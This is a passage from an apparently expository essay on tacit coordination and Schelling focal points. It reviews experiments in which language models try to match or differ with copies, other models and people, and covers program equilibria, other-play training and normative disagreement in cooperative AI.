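The models also differed widely, which the averages don't show. Gemini 2.5 Pro responded strongly to the incentives, agreeing with its copy 61% of the time when picking, 85% when trying to match and 12% when trying to differ. Gemma 3 27B's rates were 92%, 92% and 93%, so the incentives made almost no difference to how often it agreed with its copy. Claude Sonnet 4 agreed with its copy less often when it was trying to match (79%) than when it was not (89%), so it would have earned more by choosing as it usually did.

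The models' most common answers changed when they were trying to match, which habit can't explain. When they picked a number freely, 37% of their answers were 7, 33% were 42 and 6% were 1, but when they were trying to match, 79% were 1. The letter E, the most common in English text, rose from 8% to 50% of answers. Mehta and colleagues had seen the same kind of switch to 1 in people.

It is harder to tell whether the models reached these answers by reasoning about their partners or by recalling a convention. Most of them wrote out some reasoning before answering, and Ballestero and colleagues had another model classify it. When matching was rewarded, the most common approaches were to predict what would come to the partner's mind and to look for an answer that some rule singled out. The share of texts with such strategic reasoning was 68 percentage points higher than in the picking treatment,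 while agreement differed much less between the two. Perhaps some models gave long explanations for answers they would have chosen anyway.

Changing the partner's description is a more direct test. In the main experiment, the instructions described the partner as another language model. Describing it as an identical copy raised agreement by 1.7 percentage points when matching was rewarded and lowered it by 2.0 points when differing was rewarded. Describing it as "another person" changed the rates by about one point. The models' written reasoning took the new partner into account, but their success barely changed. If their answers depended on a detailed prediction of that partner's choice, one would expect a larger effect. But the models may still have reasoned about their partner and concluded that the same answer was best with any partner.

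### A signal with no agreed meaning

To separate reasoning about a partner from knowledge of conventions, we need a game that has no convention to know. Hayler, Chirra and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents*, used one in which Alice sees either a cat or a dog, and Bob, behind a wall, can guess which it is. Both win 10 if he guesses correctly and lose 10 if he doesn't. Alice can turn on a light that Bob can see, or leave it off, at no cost. She can also pay 5 to remove the wall. (Either player can end the game for a small sum instead.)

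Turning on the light could mean either "cat" or "dog". If Bob interprets the signal as Alice intends with probability *p*, and guesses accordingly, signalling has an expected value of 10*p* − 10(1 − *p*), or 20*p* − 10. Removing the wall guarantees 10 − 5 = 5. Alice should therefore signal only if *p* is above 3/4, and she has no reason to be that confident with a stranger.

In one game, Gemini 3 Pro played Alice and wrote that there was no inherent reason for "on" to mean cat or dog. It then decided that "on" usually goes with the first option, the cat. GPT-5.2 played Bob and wrote that the natural convention was for "on" to mean dog. Both models reasoned about their partner, but each assumed the partner would share its idea of what was natural.

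GPT-5.2, playing Alice, did even worse when it was told that its partner was a copy. It removed the wall in about 75% of trials without this information, but in only about 5% when the instructions described Bob as an identical instance of the same model. Instead, it nearly always turned on the light, whichever animal it saw, so the light gave Bob no information about the animal. In *Theory of Scene*, Yuan, Fang and colleagues (2026) found a related weakness in a multi-step game. Copies predicted each other's choice of target with over 90% accuracy when they had to choose the same one, but only about 30% when they had to choose different ones.

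Some of the newest models have also played the cat and dog game, with mixed results. More reasoning effort led Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 to remove the wall more often. But GPT-5.6 Sol removed it far less often than the older GPT-5.2, and the small Qwen3-14B played much better than the huge Qwen3-Max-Thinking.

These failures make it more likely that the models relied on habits and conventions they already shared when they succeeded with numbers and flowers. A player who could coordinate just by reasoning about its partner should at least recognise when there is nothing to coordinate on.

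### Whose conventions?

Schelling's and Mehta's results have been in print for decades, so a model may simply have learned that people who want to match on a number say 1. If so, the models now follow the convention more faithfully than people do. These were the two most common answers to some of the questions when Ballestero and colleagues rewarded matching, with all the models pooled:

| Question | People | Models |
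|---|---|---|
| Car maker | Ford 47%, Toyota 23% | Toyota 98%, Ford 2% |
| City | New York 50%, Paris 23% | Paris 53%, New York 27% |
| Flower | Rose 84%, daisy 8% | Rose 95%, sunflower 4% |
| Letter | A 73%, E 6% | E 50%, A 46% |
| Month | November 36%, January 29% | January 51%, July 15% |
| Positive number | 2 33%, 1 22% | 1 79%, 7 14% |

Many of the people chose November, presumably because they took part on 24 November, much as Mehta's subjects had chosen the date of their own experiment. The models were also tested in November, but their instructions didn't give the date, and November was not among their five most common answers. Ford and New York are likewise natural choices for Americans who expect to be playing with other Americans. The models' answers look more like the choices of someone who has read a great deal from all over the world.

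The models share something with people, but their set of focal points is different. A theorist who predicted the models' choices from a careful study of the Americans would have been right about the flower but wrong about the car, the city, the letter, the month and the number.

### When the aim is to differ

Copies of a model are good at choosing the same answer but bad at choosing different ones. If a model always gives the same answer to the same instructions, two copies with the same instructions will match every time, even when the task requires different answers. To differ, they need either some randomness or something that distinguishes them.

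Ballestero and colleagues varied the temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's choice of each word is. In all three treatments, copies agreed less at higher temperatures. Changing the temperature can therefore make models better at matching only by making them worse at differing, and vice versa. Even at the extreme settings, models were still better than people at matching and worse at differing.

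Copies of the same model agreed 26% of the time in the ordinary divergence treatment, but only 12% of the time when asked to list a hundred valid answers and then choose one at random. A fair draw would have given less than 2%. Even so, the models had enough possible answers and could have diverged much more by using a procedure they were able to carry out.

In their written reasoning, the models usually aimed, correctly, for an obscure answer, but copies tend to find the same one. When the goal was to name different months, 30% of all the models' answers were September. Matches on the five most common months alone would occur about 15% of the time, compared with 8% for two rolls of a twelve-sided die.

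The experimenters also varied the copies by giving each one a persona with the age, gender, occupation, ethnicity and education of one of the human subjects. This brought the copies' agreement rates closer to those of people, though the copies were still worse than people at giving different answers. Between different models, personas reduced matching without making it any easier to differ.

Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues (2026) report a partial replication on newer models in *Do LLMs Beat Nash?* They told each of 13 models that its partner was running the same model, and had both choose once from a payoff table with two to ten options. Gemini 3.5 Flash reached the best joint outcome in five of the seven types of game, and GPT-5.6 Luna reached or came close to it in four. The other 11, all small models with published weights, did reasonably well when the players' choices had to match, but several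 came near the worst possible result when the choices had to differ. The two larger models did much better in those games.

The results are not enough to conclude that newer models have learned to choose different options from each other. Each copy played as either Player 1 or Player 2, and copies of the better models may have used these roles to divide the options between them. The tables also had numbers instead of the cities and flowers in Ballestero's questions, so the payoffs may have guided some of the choices.

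### Saturday night in Nottingham

*Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* uses the multiple-choice questions that Bardsley and colleagues gave to people in Amsterdam and Nottingham. The study covers more than 20 models and pools seven of them, from the Llama, Qwen and GPT-oss families, for its main comparison. Each model answered each question 90 times, with the options in three orders. The score is the agreement rate multiplied by the number of options, so choosing at random scores 1, and a group that always agrees on one of five options scores 5.

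With the seven models pooled, they beat people easily when simply picking an option. When trying to match, they kept up with people on the Amsterdam questions and did clearly worse on the Nottingham ones. Within a single family, they did better. These are the average scores for matching, first with plain instructions and then with a prompt about local culture:

| | People | Llama | Qwen | Llama, culture prompt | Qwen, culture prompt |
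|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amsterdam | 1.85 | 2.24 | 1.92 | 2.59 | 2.80 |
| Nottingham | 2.18 | 2.50 | 2.14 | 2.66 | 2.31 |

On some of the Nottingham questions, the models failed to converge on one answer as people did. One question offered Friday lunchtime, Monday morning, Saturday night, Sunday night and Wednesday evening. The overwhelming majority of people who wanted to match chose Saturday night, while the models divided mainly between two of the options. Another offered champagne, chocolate, money, a trophy or nothing as something to win. People settled on money and matched about 87% of the time. The models most often chose chocolate and matched 54% of the time.

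When the options were 1978, 1979, 1980, 1981 and 2000, people tended to choose 2000, the only year not next to any of the others. Many models chose 1979 because it is the only prime number on the list. Choosing the prime would probably work among mathematicians, as Schelling's centre of gravity would, but it fails with people who don't know which of the five numbers is prime.

The two GPT-oss models have low, medium and high settings for reasoning effort. Higher settings did not clearly improve matching and sometimes made it worse. GPT-oss-120B often wrote an elaborate argument and then chose the first option on the list, on the assumption that its partner would do the same. But the experimenters had shuffled the lists, so two copies could both follow this rule and choose different options.

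The culture prompt worked much better. With it, the models chose Saturday night almost every time in the question about times of the week, and their agreement rate rose to about 95%. However, the prompt changed several things at once. It told the model that it was from Nottingham, replaced "another LLM" with a human partner from Nottingham, and asked for an option they would both like as people from there. Since Ballestero and colleagues found that mentioning a human partner made little difference, the request to think about local tastes is the more likely cause of the gain. The models evidently contained relevant information that they hadn't been using.

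The models could also rely too much on cultural information. With the culture prompt and high reasoning effort, GPT-oss-120B often chose 1978 over 2000 because Nottingham Forest, a local football club, had won the league that year.

### Copies, other models and people

The Nottingham scores measure how well models match one another, so a high score doesn't mean that they would match a person. One question offered Colorado, Florida, Louisiana, Nevada and Ontario. People favoured Florida and scored 2.88. When the experimenters told the models to look for the option least like the others, the models chose Ontario, the only one in Canada, and scored 2.86. The two groups coordinated almost equally well among themselves, but a person who chose Florida would not have matched a model that chose Ontario.

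*Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* also reports what happened when its researchers mixed people's answers with those of GPT-oss-120B. On the Nottingham questions, the mixed group scored 0.87 less than people alone, or about 1.31. If half the answers came from each source, a quarter of random pairs would be two people, a quarter would be two copies of the model, and half would be a person and a model. People score 2.18 with each other, and the copies can hardly have scored below 1. So if *x* is the score of a person paired with the model,

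(2.18 + 1 + 2*x*)/4 ≤ 1.31

which means that *x* is at most about 1.03. In other words, the model matched people about as often as a random choice would have, or less often. This is what one would expect if it often chose the first option on a shuffled list. The culture prompt reduced the mixed group's shortfall from 0.87 to 0.49 in Nottingham, and from 0.54 to 0.09 in Amsterdam.

People would coordinate better with models on Ballestero's open questions. A person and a model would agree about 30% of the time, a rate found by multiplying the share of people who gave each common answer by the share of models that gave it, and averaging over the twelve questions. That is almost the same as the rate for two people (31%) but well below the rate for two different models (52%). The comparison is hypothetical, because people and models each answered as if playing with their own kind. A person who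 knew the models' answers could do far better, for example by saying "Toyota".

Different models can fail to coordinate because they select equilibria by different principles. Hayler and colleagues had models write programs to choose among several levers, where one lever had a payoff of 1.01 and another had a lower payoff but a big red arrow pointing to it. Gemini 3 Pro consistently chose the lever with the highest payoff, while Claude Opus 4.5 chose the one with the arrow in all six of its runs. Either principle is defensible, and two copies that follow the same one will match. But a model that follows the payoffs will fail to match one that follows the arrow, even though the payoffs favour one outcome as clearly as in Sugden's footballers example.

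The best result with human partners comes from the Bargaining Table, a game with a conflict of interest. It resembles the game of discs in Isoni's experiments, but each player secretly assigns every disc to himself or to the other player. If both assign a disc to the same player, that player gets its value; otherwise, both lose a fifth of that value. Every way of agreeing on all the discs is an equilibrium, so a board with five discs has 32 equilibria.

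A theorist who ignored the positions of the discs and treated the players alike would be left with an equilibrium in which both choose at random. Suppose the other player gives you a disc worth *v* with probability *q*. Your expected score is *qv* − 0.2(1 − *q*)*v* if you claim the disc and −0.2*qv* if you give it away. These are equal when *q* is 1/7. Both players would then claim most of the discs, disagree on three-quarters of them, and each lose about 3 points over ten boards with discs worth 104 points in total.

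*Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* pairs GPT-oss-120B with the recorded choices of 93 university students. Two students earned a combined average of about 51 points. A student and the model earned about 61, with roughly 32 going to the student. A student and a simple program that gave each disc to the nearer player earned about 66. The students had evidently been using distance as a cue, and the model's choices fitted theirs fairly well.

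Telling GPT-oss-120B to anticipate the other player's moves only slightly changed its earnings and the students', and more reasoning effort again brought no clear gain. Model size mattered much more. The smaller GPT-oss-20B earned about as much as the larger model, but the student's share fell from 32 points to 19.

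## Whether more capable agents could coordinate by reasoning alone

The language models of 2025 and 2026 did not reliably coordinate better when they reasoned for longer. A defender of pure reason can reply that these models still reason badly, and that Schelling's limit holds only for players who, like people, think differently and cannot read each other's minds. Very capable agents might all reason in the same way, or read each other's code, so it is an open question whether they would still need focal points.

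### Exact copies

The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter argued that identical reasoning is enough for players to coordinate. In *Metamagical Themas* (1985), he describes a prisoner's dilemma that he sent to twenty friends in 1983. Each friend answered C (cooperate) or D (defect), and Hofstadter scored that answer against each of the other nineteen. Two cooperators earned $3 each, and two defectors earned $1 each. If one defected and the other cooperated, the defector earned $5 and the cooperator earned nothing. So each player would get $57 if everybody cooperated and $19 if everybody defected.

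Two schoolchildren who divide 507 by 13 will both get 39, although neither influences the other. Hofstadter argued that if reasoning gives an answer to the dilemma, everyone who reasons well will reach the same one. Either everyone cooperates and gets $57 each, or everyone defects and gets $19 each, so each player should cooperate. He called players superrational if they reason this way and count on each other to do the same.

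Fourteen of the friends defected and six cooperated, so each defector got $43 and each cooperator got $15. One defector said that his choice wouldn't affect anybody else's, so he might as well treat the other answers as fixed. This objection is strong among friends, who may think differently from one another, but much weaker between two exact copies with the same instructions and no source of randomness, because one can't defect while the other cooperates.

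Sinishaw and colleagues included a prisoner's dilemma in their games between copies. Most of the small models scored between 0.2 and 0.65, on a scale where 0 is the result of mutual defection and 1 is the best joint result. But every partner was a copy, so we can't tell whether the models reasoned like Hofstadter or would have cooperated with anybody.

If we accept superrationality, it settles the prisoner's dilemma and leads Sugden's two footballers to choose right. Holmes and Moriarty still can't use it to work out where to meet, because Hofstadter's argument assumes that reasoning gives an answer. Picking Dover over Canterbury isn't a mistake like getting 49 for 507 divided by 13, so two perfectly rational strangers can pick different stations.

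Exact copies will still meet, because whatever arbitrary step leads one of them to Dover will lead the other there too. Neither needs to know beforehand which station it will be. This weakens premise 3, that expectations converge through details outside the payoffs, since copies can match without forming any expectations. But they match because they have the same mechanism and the same information, which doesn't follow from their being rational. If one copy sees the stations listed in a different order, the two may choose different stations, and a third traveller who wants to join them has to find out where such copies go.

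Players also need to be very sure that they are alike. Hofstadter's friend Bob Wolf imagined twenty people in separate cubicles, each with a button. Anyone who pushes gets $100. If nobody pushes, everybody gets $1,000, but if anyone pushes, those who refrained get nothing. If each of the other nineteen independently refrains with probability *r*, refraining pays 1,000*r*¹⁹ dollars on average, which is more than the $100 for pushing only if *r* is above about 0.89.

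Hofstadter noticed that a small doubt grows in this game. If you waver slightly, the others are probably wavering too, which gives you a reason to waver more. He thought clever players would see this sooner, and that a group of slower ones might be more likely to collect the $1,000. So it isn't obvious that extra intelligence would help, even when one equilibrium is plainly better for everyone.

### Copies that must differ

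In another of Hofstadter's puzzles, reasoning alike is a handicap. An oil tycoon offers a billion dollars to twenty people on the condition that exactly one of them replies. If they all reason their way to the same choice, either everyone replies or no one does, and nobody wins. Their best shared strategy is for each to reply with probability 1/20, which makes the chance of exactly one reply 20 × (1/20) × (19/20)¹⁹, or about 38%.

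When two copies choose among *n* equally good options, their chance of a clash is given by the formula for the agreement rate, *p*₁² + *p*₂² + …. This sum is smallest, at 1/*n*, when all the probabilities are equal. The copies therefore choose different options with probability at most 1 − 1/*n*, which is 50% for two options and 90% for ten. Yuan and colleagues prove the limit for any number of agents. For example, four copies with four tasks all choose different tasks at most 3/4 × 1/2 × 1/4 of the time, or about 9%.

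No amount of intelligence raises these limits, because a better plan would require one copy to act differently from the other. *Randomness is sometimes necessary for coordination* (2026) describes one remedy, in which each agent draws and announces a random string of bits, and the agents then divide the work by the order of the strings. Two 20-bit strings match only about once in a million draws. However, the agents have to send messages, which Schelling's players can't do.

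A role can also distinguish the copies, though a name alone isn't enough. Yuan and colleagues called one copy the Leader and the other the Follower in a game where they had to collect different balls. At temperature zero, pairs given only these titles never completed the task. The titles helped when the researchers also told each copy to work out a division of labour from the scene and do the part that fitted its role. Across all the tasks in that test environment, including those where the copies had to choose the same target, this method succeeded 99.6% of the time, compared with 71.1% when each copy tried to predict the other.

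Yuan and colleagues point out that one scene can have several sensible divisions, since agents can order the targets by position, name, distance or difficulty. Agents that reason alike settle on the same division more readily than agents that reason differently. This illustrates premise 4, because the order that both agents will find natural depends on the particular pair.

### Programs that can read each other

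Perhaps agents don't need to be alike if each can see exactly how the other will decide. In *Program Equilibrium*, Tennenholtz (2004) imagined players who submit computer programs to play for them. Each program can read the other's text before choosing. In the prisoner's dilemma, a player can submit a program that cooperates if the other program is identical to it and defects otherwise.

With the payoffs used earlier, two players who both submit this program get 50 each. If one submits anything else, the texts no longer match, so the other program plays aggressively and the player who deviated gets at most 20. Neither player therefore gains by changing his program alone. Tennenholtz called such a pair of programs a program equilibrium. With it, both players are friendly in a game played only once, which standard theory rules out for rational players.

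Later writers named this program CliqueBot. *Math for AI safety* (2026) calls it a poor citizen because it does not cooperate with a program that behaves identically but is formatted differently. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, by Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, likewise describes Tennenholtz's equilibria as very brittle, and studies programs that run each other instead of comparing texts.

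A third approach uses proofs. A program called FairBot cooperates if it finds a proof that its opponent will cooperate with it, and otherwise defects. Two FairBots cooperate with each other, even though each one's choice depends on the other's, because of a result in logic called Löb's theorem. Let *P* be the statement that both cooperate. If *P* had a proof, each FairBot would find it and cooperate, so *P* would be true. The proof system can itself prove this conditional, "if *P* has a proof, then *P*". According to Löb's theorem, a system that can prove such a conditional can also prove *P*. A proof of *P* therefore exists, and both programs cooperate if they search far enough to find it. FairBot also can't be exploited, as long as the proof system proves only true statements.

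A program that can inspect its opponent has an advantage over Schelling's players because it doesn't have to guess and therefore doesn't need hints. But whoever writes the program has to choose it before seeing the opponent's program, and that choice is itself a game with many equilibria.

Tennenholtz proved that a program equilibrium can produce any outcome that the players could reach by choosing their strategies independently, as long as each player gets at least what the others can hold him down to. In our prisoner's dilemma that minimum is 20. Suppose both players submit a program that makes player 1 friendly half the time and player 2 friendly always, but plays aggressively if the other player's program is different. Player 1 then averages 55 and player 2 averages 25. Player 2 can't do better by submitting something else, because he would then get at most 20. The same program with the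 roles reversed, which favours player 2, is also an equilibrium. If each player submits the version that favours himself, the programs don't match and both get 20.

Mutual aggression also remains an equilibrium. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) shows that whenever a pair of fixed choices is an equilibrium of the original game, the programs that always make those choices are a program equilibrium. Transparency therefore adds equilibria without removing any. The ordinary prisoner's dilemma lay outside Schelling's strong claim because reasoning left only one outcome. Once the players can read each other's code, there are several equilibria, so the claim applies.

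Two programs can each be sensible on their own and still fail to cooperate. CliqueBot and FairBot each cooperate with their own copies, but when they meet, CliqueBot defects because FairBot's text differs from its own, so FairBot defects too. Reading code doesn't get Holmes and Moriarty to the same station either. If each sends a program that goes wherever the other's program is going, neither program ever produces an answer. One of them has to choose the station, and they need some way to settle which of them does. They could keep revising their programs after reading each other's, but then they would be negotiating, and each would have a reason to hold out.

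In *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022) found that even the outcomes of single games between such programs were often counterintuitive, and listed ten open problems. Duclaux and colleagues have since solved one of these problems and checked their proofs by computer. They also extended the theory to agents who know less about each other, for instance only that they come from the same family of models.

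In their prisoner's dilemma experiments, greater transparency led to more cooperation under replicator dynamics, a process in which programs that earn more become more common. This process sometimes solves the selection problem. In a population of unconditional defectors and copies of one CliqueBot, CliqueBot takes over, because it earns 50 with copies of itself and never earns less than the defectors do. But if two CliqueBots with different texts compete, whichever starts out more common wins, so a theorist has to look at the population's history to know which text will prevail.

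### Agents trained apart

Most agents that meet will be neither copies of each other nor transparent to each other. Machine-learning researchers use the term "zero-shot coordination" for cooperating with an unfamiliar partner without practising together first. The usual way to train an agent is self-play, in which it practises against itself. This works well for chess and poker, but in cooperative games it produces private conventions that fail with anyone else.

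Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, illustrated the problem with ten levers. Two strangers each pull one, and they win 1 point if they pull the same one. If nothing distinguishes the levers, they can only pick at random and average 0.1. Now reduce the prize for one lever to 0.9. Two players who stick to the nine better levers match one time in nine and average 0.11, while two who both pull the worse lever get 0.9 every time. (It is the same trick that led people to choose 9 from the list 10, 10, 10, 9.)

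Other-play is a training method that leads agents to choose the 0.9 lever. During training, it randomly relabels the partner's version of the game in ways that leave the payoffs unchanged. An agent that has learned to pull the third lever may then find its partner pulling any of the nine, so it earns little. No other lever pays 0.9, so relabeling never moves that one, and agents that have learned to pull it still match. Agents trained by self-play never choose it, because they can always earn a full point with the partner they trained with. In Hanabi, a card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own, other-play also raised scores between separately trained agents and, in preliminary tests, with people.

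Hu and colleagues contrasted their method, other-play, with Schelling's focal points. Other-play uses no labels, so it weakens premises 2 and 3: the payoffs sometimes single out an outcome, though not the one a player seeking the highest payoff would look for. But it assumes that the designers have agreed on a training method, because an agent that pulls the 0.9 lever gets nothing if its partner learned to pull the third lever.

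Even designers who all use other-play can fail to coordinate. Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues (2021), in *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination*, showed this with a two-round version of Crawford and Haller's game that has two levers instead of two doors. The players gain 1 each time they match and lose 1 each time they miss. If they match in the first round, the rule that both repeat their choice is as good as the rule that both switch, as with the doors.

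Both rules average 0 in the first round and 0.5 in the second, so other-play gives no reason to prefer either. But when a player who repeats meets one who switches, every match in the first round leads to a miss in the second, where they average −0.5. They would do better picking at random throughout. Hu and colleagues had argued that other-play was the best rule designers could agree on, but their proof assumed that only one policy could score highest.

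Treutlein and colleagues repaired the method by adding a tie-breaker. Each designer trains several policies, scores them with a fixed function that all the designers share, and keeps the one with the highest score. In their experiments, the function was a neural network with random weights. When designers had up to 32 policies to choose from, separately trained agents came close to the best possible result. Treutlein and colleagues also proved that the repaired method is optimal for the problem as they formalised it.

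They didn't consider this a satisfactory solution, and they were right. A set of random weights that everybody has agreed to use is an arbitrary convention, and the method was supposed to make such conventions unnecessary. They suggested a stricter problem in which designers may share general ideas but no code, parameters or random seeds, though they admitted that the line between a general idea and a detail is vague. For example, "prefer the simpler policy" sounds like a general idea, but two designers could program it differently and so rank the same policies differently.

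More recent work by Hayler and colleagues replaces the training method with a written principle, a short text telling language models to avoid any convention that they could swap for an equivalent one. In the cat and dog game, models from different companies then consistently gave up points to remove the wall and earned the safe 5 points. The text also reduced failures in six of nine games for Grok 4.1 Fast and in five of nine for GPT-5.2. But in games where the players had time to build a convention during play, the text made them too cautious to do so.

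Ignoring labels also has a drawback. In one of Hayler's games, programs written by different models scored almost perfectly by matching letters to numbers in their usual order, while methods that can't use labels would have taken a smaller, safe reward. But relying on the usual order fails when the agents read different languages, since cat comes before dog in English but *Hund* comes before *Katze* in German. Whether a designer should tell an agent to use or avoid alphabetical order therefore depends on which agents it will meet.

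### Different standards of fairness

The levers involve no conflict of interest. Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues (2021), in *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI*, studied agents that negotiate for different owners. In one of their games, both players get nothing unless they choose the same option. If both choose B, the first gets 4 and the second gets 1. If both choose S, each gets 2. They could also toss a coin that both can see, which gives them 3 and 1.5 on average. Each of three respectable standards recommends a different solution:

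| Standard | Both choose B | Both choose S | Toss a coin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest total | **5** | 4 | 4.5 |
| Most for the worse-off player | 1 | **2** | 1.5 |
| Largest product (Nash) | 4 | 4 | **4.5** |

None of these standards favours a player because of who he is. If one company trains its agent to maximise the total and another trains its agent to help the worse-off player, both may consider their agents fair, but the first agent will choose B, the second S, and both will get nothing. Stastny and colleagues call this normative disagreement. It doesn't arise in their symmetric game, where one option gives the players 3 and 2 and the other gives them 2 and 3, because the coin is the best choice under every impartial standard.

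The experiments used small agents trained by the methods of the time. In games like the prisoner's dilemma, where only one outcome looks like cooperation, separately trained agents generally cooperated. In lopsided bargaining games, they did slightly worse than agents trained together if they shared a standard, and much worse if they didn't. In one game, an agent treated its partner's attempt to be fair as cheating and punished it.

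More capable agents may not be able to reason their way to the same standard. Schelling noted that Nash and Braithwaite, both excellent mathematicians, had proposed conflicting solutions. Stastny and colleagues compare four standards on five properties, including impartiality, independence from the units of payoff, and the requirement that nobody should lose when the available payoffs improve. None of the four has all five properties, so anyone who chooses among them has to decide which property to give up. An argument may exist that would persuade every rational agent to give up the same one, but until someone produces it, premise 2 holds in these games, and which standard an agent has learned is an empirical question.

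Agents can avoid some of these disagreements by being flexible. Stastny and colleagues built agents that each have a list of acceptable standards and switch to another when their partner seems to be following a different one. Coordination failed only when the two lists shared no standard. But a flexible agent that meets an inflexible one ends up following the inflexible agent's standard, so a company may gain by shortening its agent's list. This is Schelling's logic of commitment, and if both companies follow it, their lists may no longer overlap.

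### A frequency for strangers

Coordination is hardest for players with no common designer, language or history. Schelling mentions such a case in a footnote. In 1959 the physicists Giuseppe Cocconi and Philip Morrison asked at what radio frequency we should listen for signals from another civilisation. Searching the whole enormous range for a weak signal would be difficult, so they proposed 1420 megacycles per second, the frequency at which neutral hydrogen emits radio waves. Hydrogen is the most plentiful element, so they thought every observer in the universe must know this "unique, objective standard of frequency".

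If they were right, an objective feature can replace shared culture. A frequency of exactly 1,000 megacycles is a round number only for people who count in tens and measure time in seconds, whereas the hydrogen line stands out in any units, just as the 0.9 lever stands out after any relabelling. Premise 4 is weaker here than in any earlier case, because someone could arrive at 1420 megacycles without knowing anything about the strangers' language, art or history.

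He would still have to assume that they have studied radio waves from space, though anyone able to send a signal between stars probably has. He would also have to assume that they would single out the hydrogen line itself. A sender might worry that hydrogen's natural emission would drown out his signal, and transmit at twice or half that frequency. Those frequencies don't depend on our units either. As with repeating and switching, several candidates then stay the same under every relabelling, and more knowledgeable astronomers would think of more of them.

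The listeners also need to recognise the signal. Cocconi and Morrison suggested pulses that count out small prime numbers, or simple sums. Whether a number is prime is an objective fact, but the language models that chose 1979, the only prime on the list, still failed to match the people in Nottingham who chose 2000.

Truly rational minds might all prefer the simplest candidate. Treutlein and colleagues thought that a shared preference for simplicity might break some ties, and that it would favour repeating a successful choice over switching. But their other-play agents, which had no such preference built in, learned to switch just as well as they learned to repeat.

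## What tests of cooperation between AI agents can predict

If we can't deduce by reasoning alone which option two agents will both find natural, we have to watch them play. Schelling wanted to do this with people. In the sixth chapter of his book, he asks whether players more often avoid ruining each other when the pieces have familiar names, or when the players share a temperament and a culture. He also wanted to compare a game in which pieces move one square at a time with one in which several pieces can cross the board at once and any clash is ruinous. Small steps give players time to notice a mistake and adapt, but Schelling wondered whether they also invite riskier play. In another experiment, two players would take over somebody else's game midway, and he would test whether telling them how it had started changed the outcome.

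Schelling warned against applying the results directly to war. He considered such experiments basic research, mainly about how players perceive each other and communicate, and much less about their motives. Tests of AI agents avoid part of this problem, because the model tested can be the same one a company later deploys. The deployed model's partners, instructions and stakes may still be different.

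### Where models agree and where they differ

*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) tested 25 models from seven developers in 38 standard games. The models behaved similarly in auctions and other contests, with competitiveness scores between 0.28 and 0.38. Their success rates in coordination games were also similar, from 0.62 to 0.85. But in games like the prisoner's dilemma, GPT-5 Nano cooperated 1.5% of the time and Claude Opus 4.6 71.5%.

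Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5 Nano didn't face the same opponents. Sixteen mostly cheaper models, including GPT-5 Nano, played one another as well as fixed strategies, while nine leading models played only the fixed strategies. A model that returns cooperation will look more cooperative if its partners are friendlier, so the opponents may explain part of the gap, but they can't explain most of it. Gemini 3 Flash was in the same group as GPT-5 Nano and cooperated 56.8% of the time. After a partner had just cooperated, Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 92.8% of the time and GPT-5 Nano 2.1%.

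This looks like Schelling's line between zero-sum games, which a theorist can solve alone, and games with some common interest. The match is looser than it looks, though. Schelling thought that coordination depends on details outside the payoffs, yet the coordination scores were close together. (Two groups of travellers can each meet 75% of the time and still prefer different stations, so similar scores don't imply similar choices.)

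The prisoner's dilemma is also an awkward fit for Schelling's argument, because reasoning seems to leave only one outcome. In a ten-round game, a player who cares only about points should defect in the last round, because nobody can punish him afterwards. Both players can foresee this, so they have no reason to cooperate in round nine either, and so on back to the start. The models still differed enormously in how they played, but this supports only Schelling's weak claim that actual play is an empirical matter.

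But the backward argument assumes that each player expects the other to follow it. In Affonso's version, mutual cooperation earns each player 3 points and mutual defection 1, while a lone defector gets 5 and his partner nothing. Suppose the partner plays tit-for-tat, cooperating first and then copying the other player's last move. Defecting throughout earns 5 + 9 × 1 = 14 points, cooperating throughout earns 30, and cooperating until a final defection earns 9 × 3 + 5 = 32. Against a partner who always defects, defecting throughout is best. So the best way to play the first nine rounds depends on what a player expects the partner to do, as Schelling would have said.

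Gemini 3 Pro came closest to the 32-point pattern. It cooperated more than half the time through round nine and never in round ten. Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 still cooperated about 57% of the time in round ten. No belief about the partner can justify cooperating in that round if only points matter.

*Ex Machina* (Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues, 2026) tests Schelling's line more cleanly. In it, AI investors decide whether to withdraw early from a fund. Suppose ten people have each put in 1, and six of them can withdraw. To pay out 1, the fund must sell assets worth 1.25. The remaining assets are then multiplied by 2*θ*, where *θ* measures the strength of the economy from 0 to 1.

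If nobody else withdraws, an investor who stays gets 2*θ*, which is better than 1 when *θ* is above 1/2. If the other five withdraw, the fund has 10 − 6.25 = 3.75 left for five people, and each gets 0.75 × 2*θ*, which is better than 1 only when *θ* is above 2/3. So whatever the others do, an investor should withdraw if *θ* is below 1/2 and stay if it is above 2/3. Between those values, everybody staying and everybody withdrawing are both equilibria.

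When the economy was very weak or very strong, the language models did what the theory predicts, and so did simpler programs that learn by trial and error. In the middle range, where Schelling would have expected pure theory to fail, the simpler programs settled on a sharp cutoff, but language models with identical instructions made different predictions about one another, and only some of them withdrew. If each investor instead sees only a slightly inaccurate private report of *θ*, the theory predicts that all investors will use a single cutoff, and the language models' choices clustered around it.

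### Groups and markets

Schelling's question about players with similar backgrounds now has a partial answer for models. In *Representational Similarity and Model Behavior in Multi-Agent Interaction*, Potter, Eisape and colleagues (2026) fed the same texts to 23 models and measured how similarly each pair represented them internally. All 276 pairs, including each model with itself, then played games. In one, a player thought of a word beginning with a given letter and gave a one-word hint, and the partner tried to guess the word. The expected number of correct guesses was about 66% higher for the most similar pairs than for the least similar. More similar pairs did better across the four cooperative games, but produced less original work in creative tasks such as writing a story together.

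This is a correlation, since nobody changed a model's representations to see whether its cooperation changed. Models from the same family tended to be more similar to each other, but there were exceptions, including the least similar pair in the set, two sizes of Google's Gemma 3.

*High Volatility and Action Bias Distinguish LLMs from Humans in Group Coordination* (Maini, Goldstone and Tiganj, 2026) describes an experiment in which it mattered how much players changed their numbers between rounds. In each round, between 2 and 17 players each named a number, and the numbers had to add up to a hidden target. The players then learned whether their total was too high or too low, and in half of the games they also learned by how much. They never saw one another's numbers.

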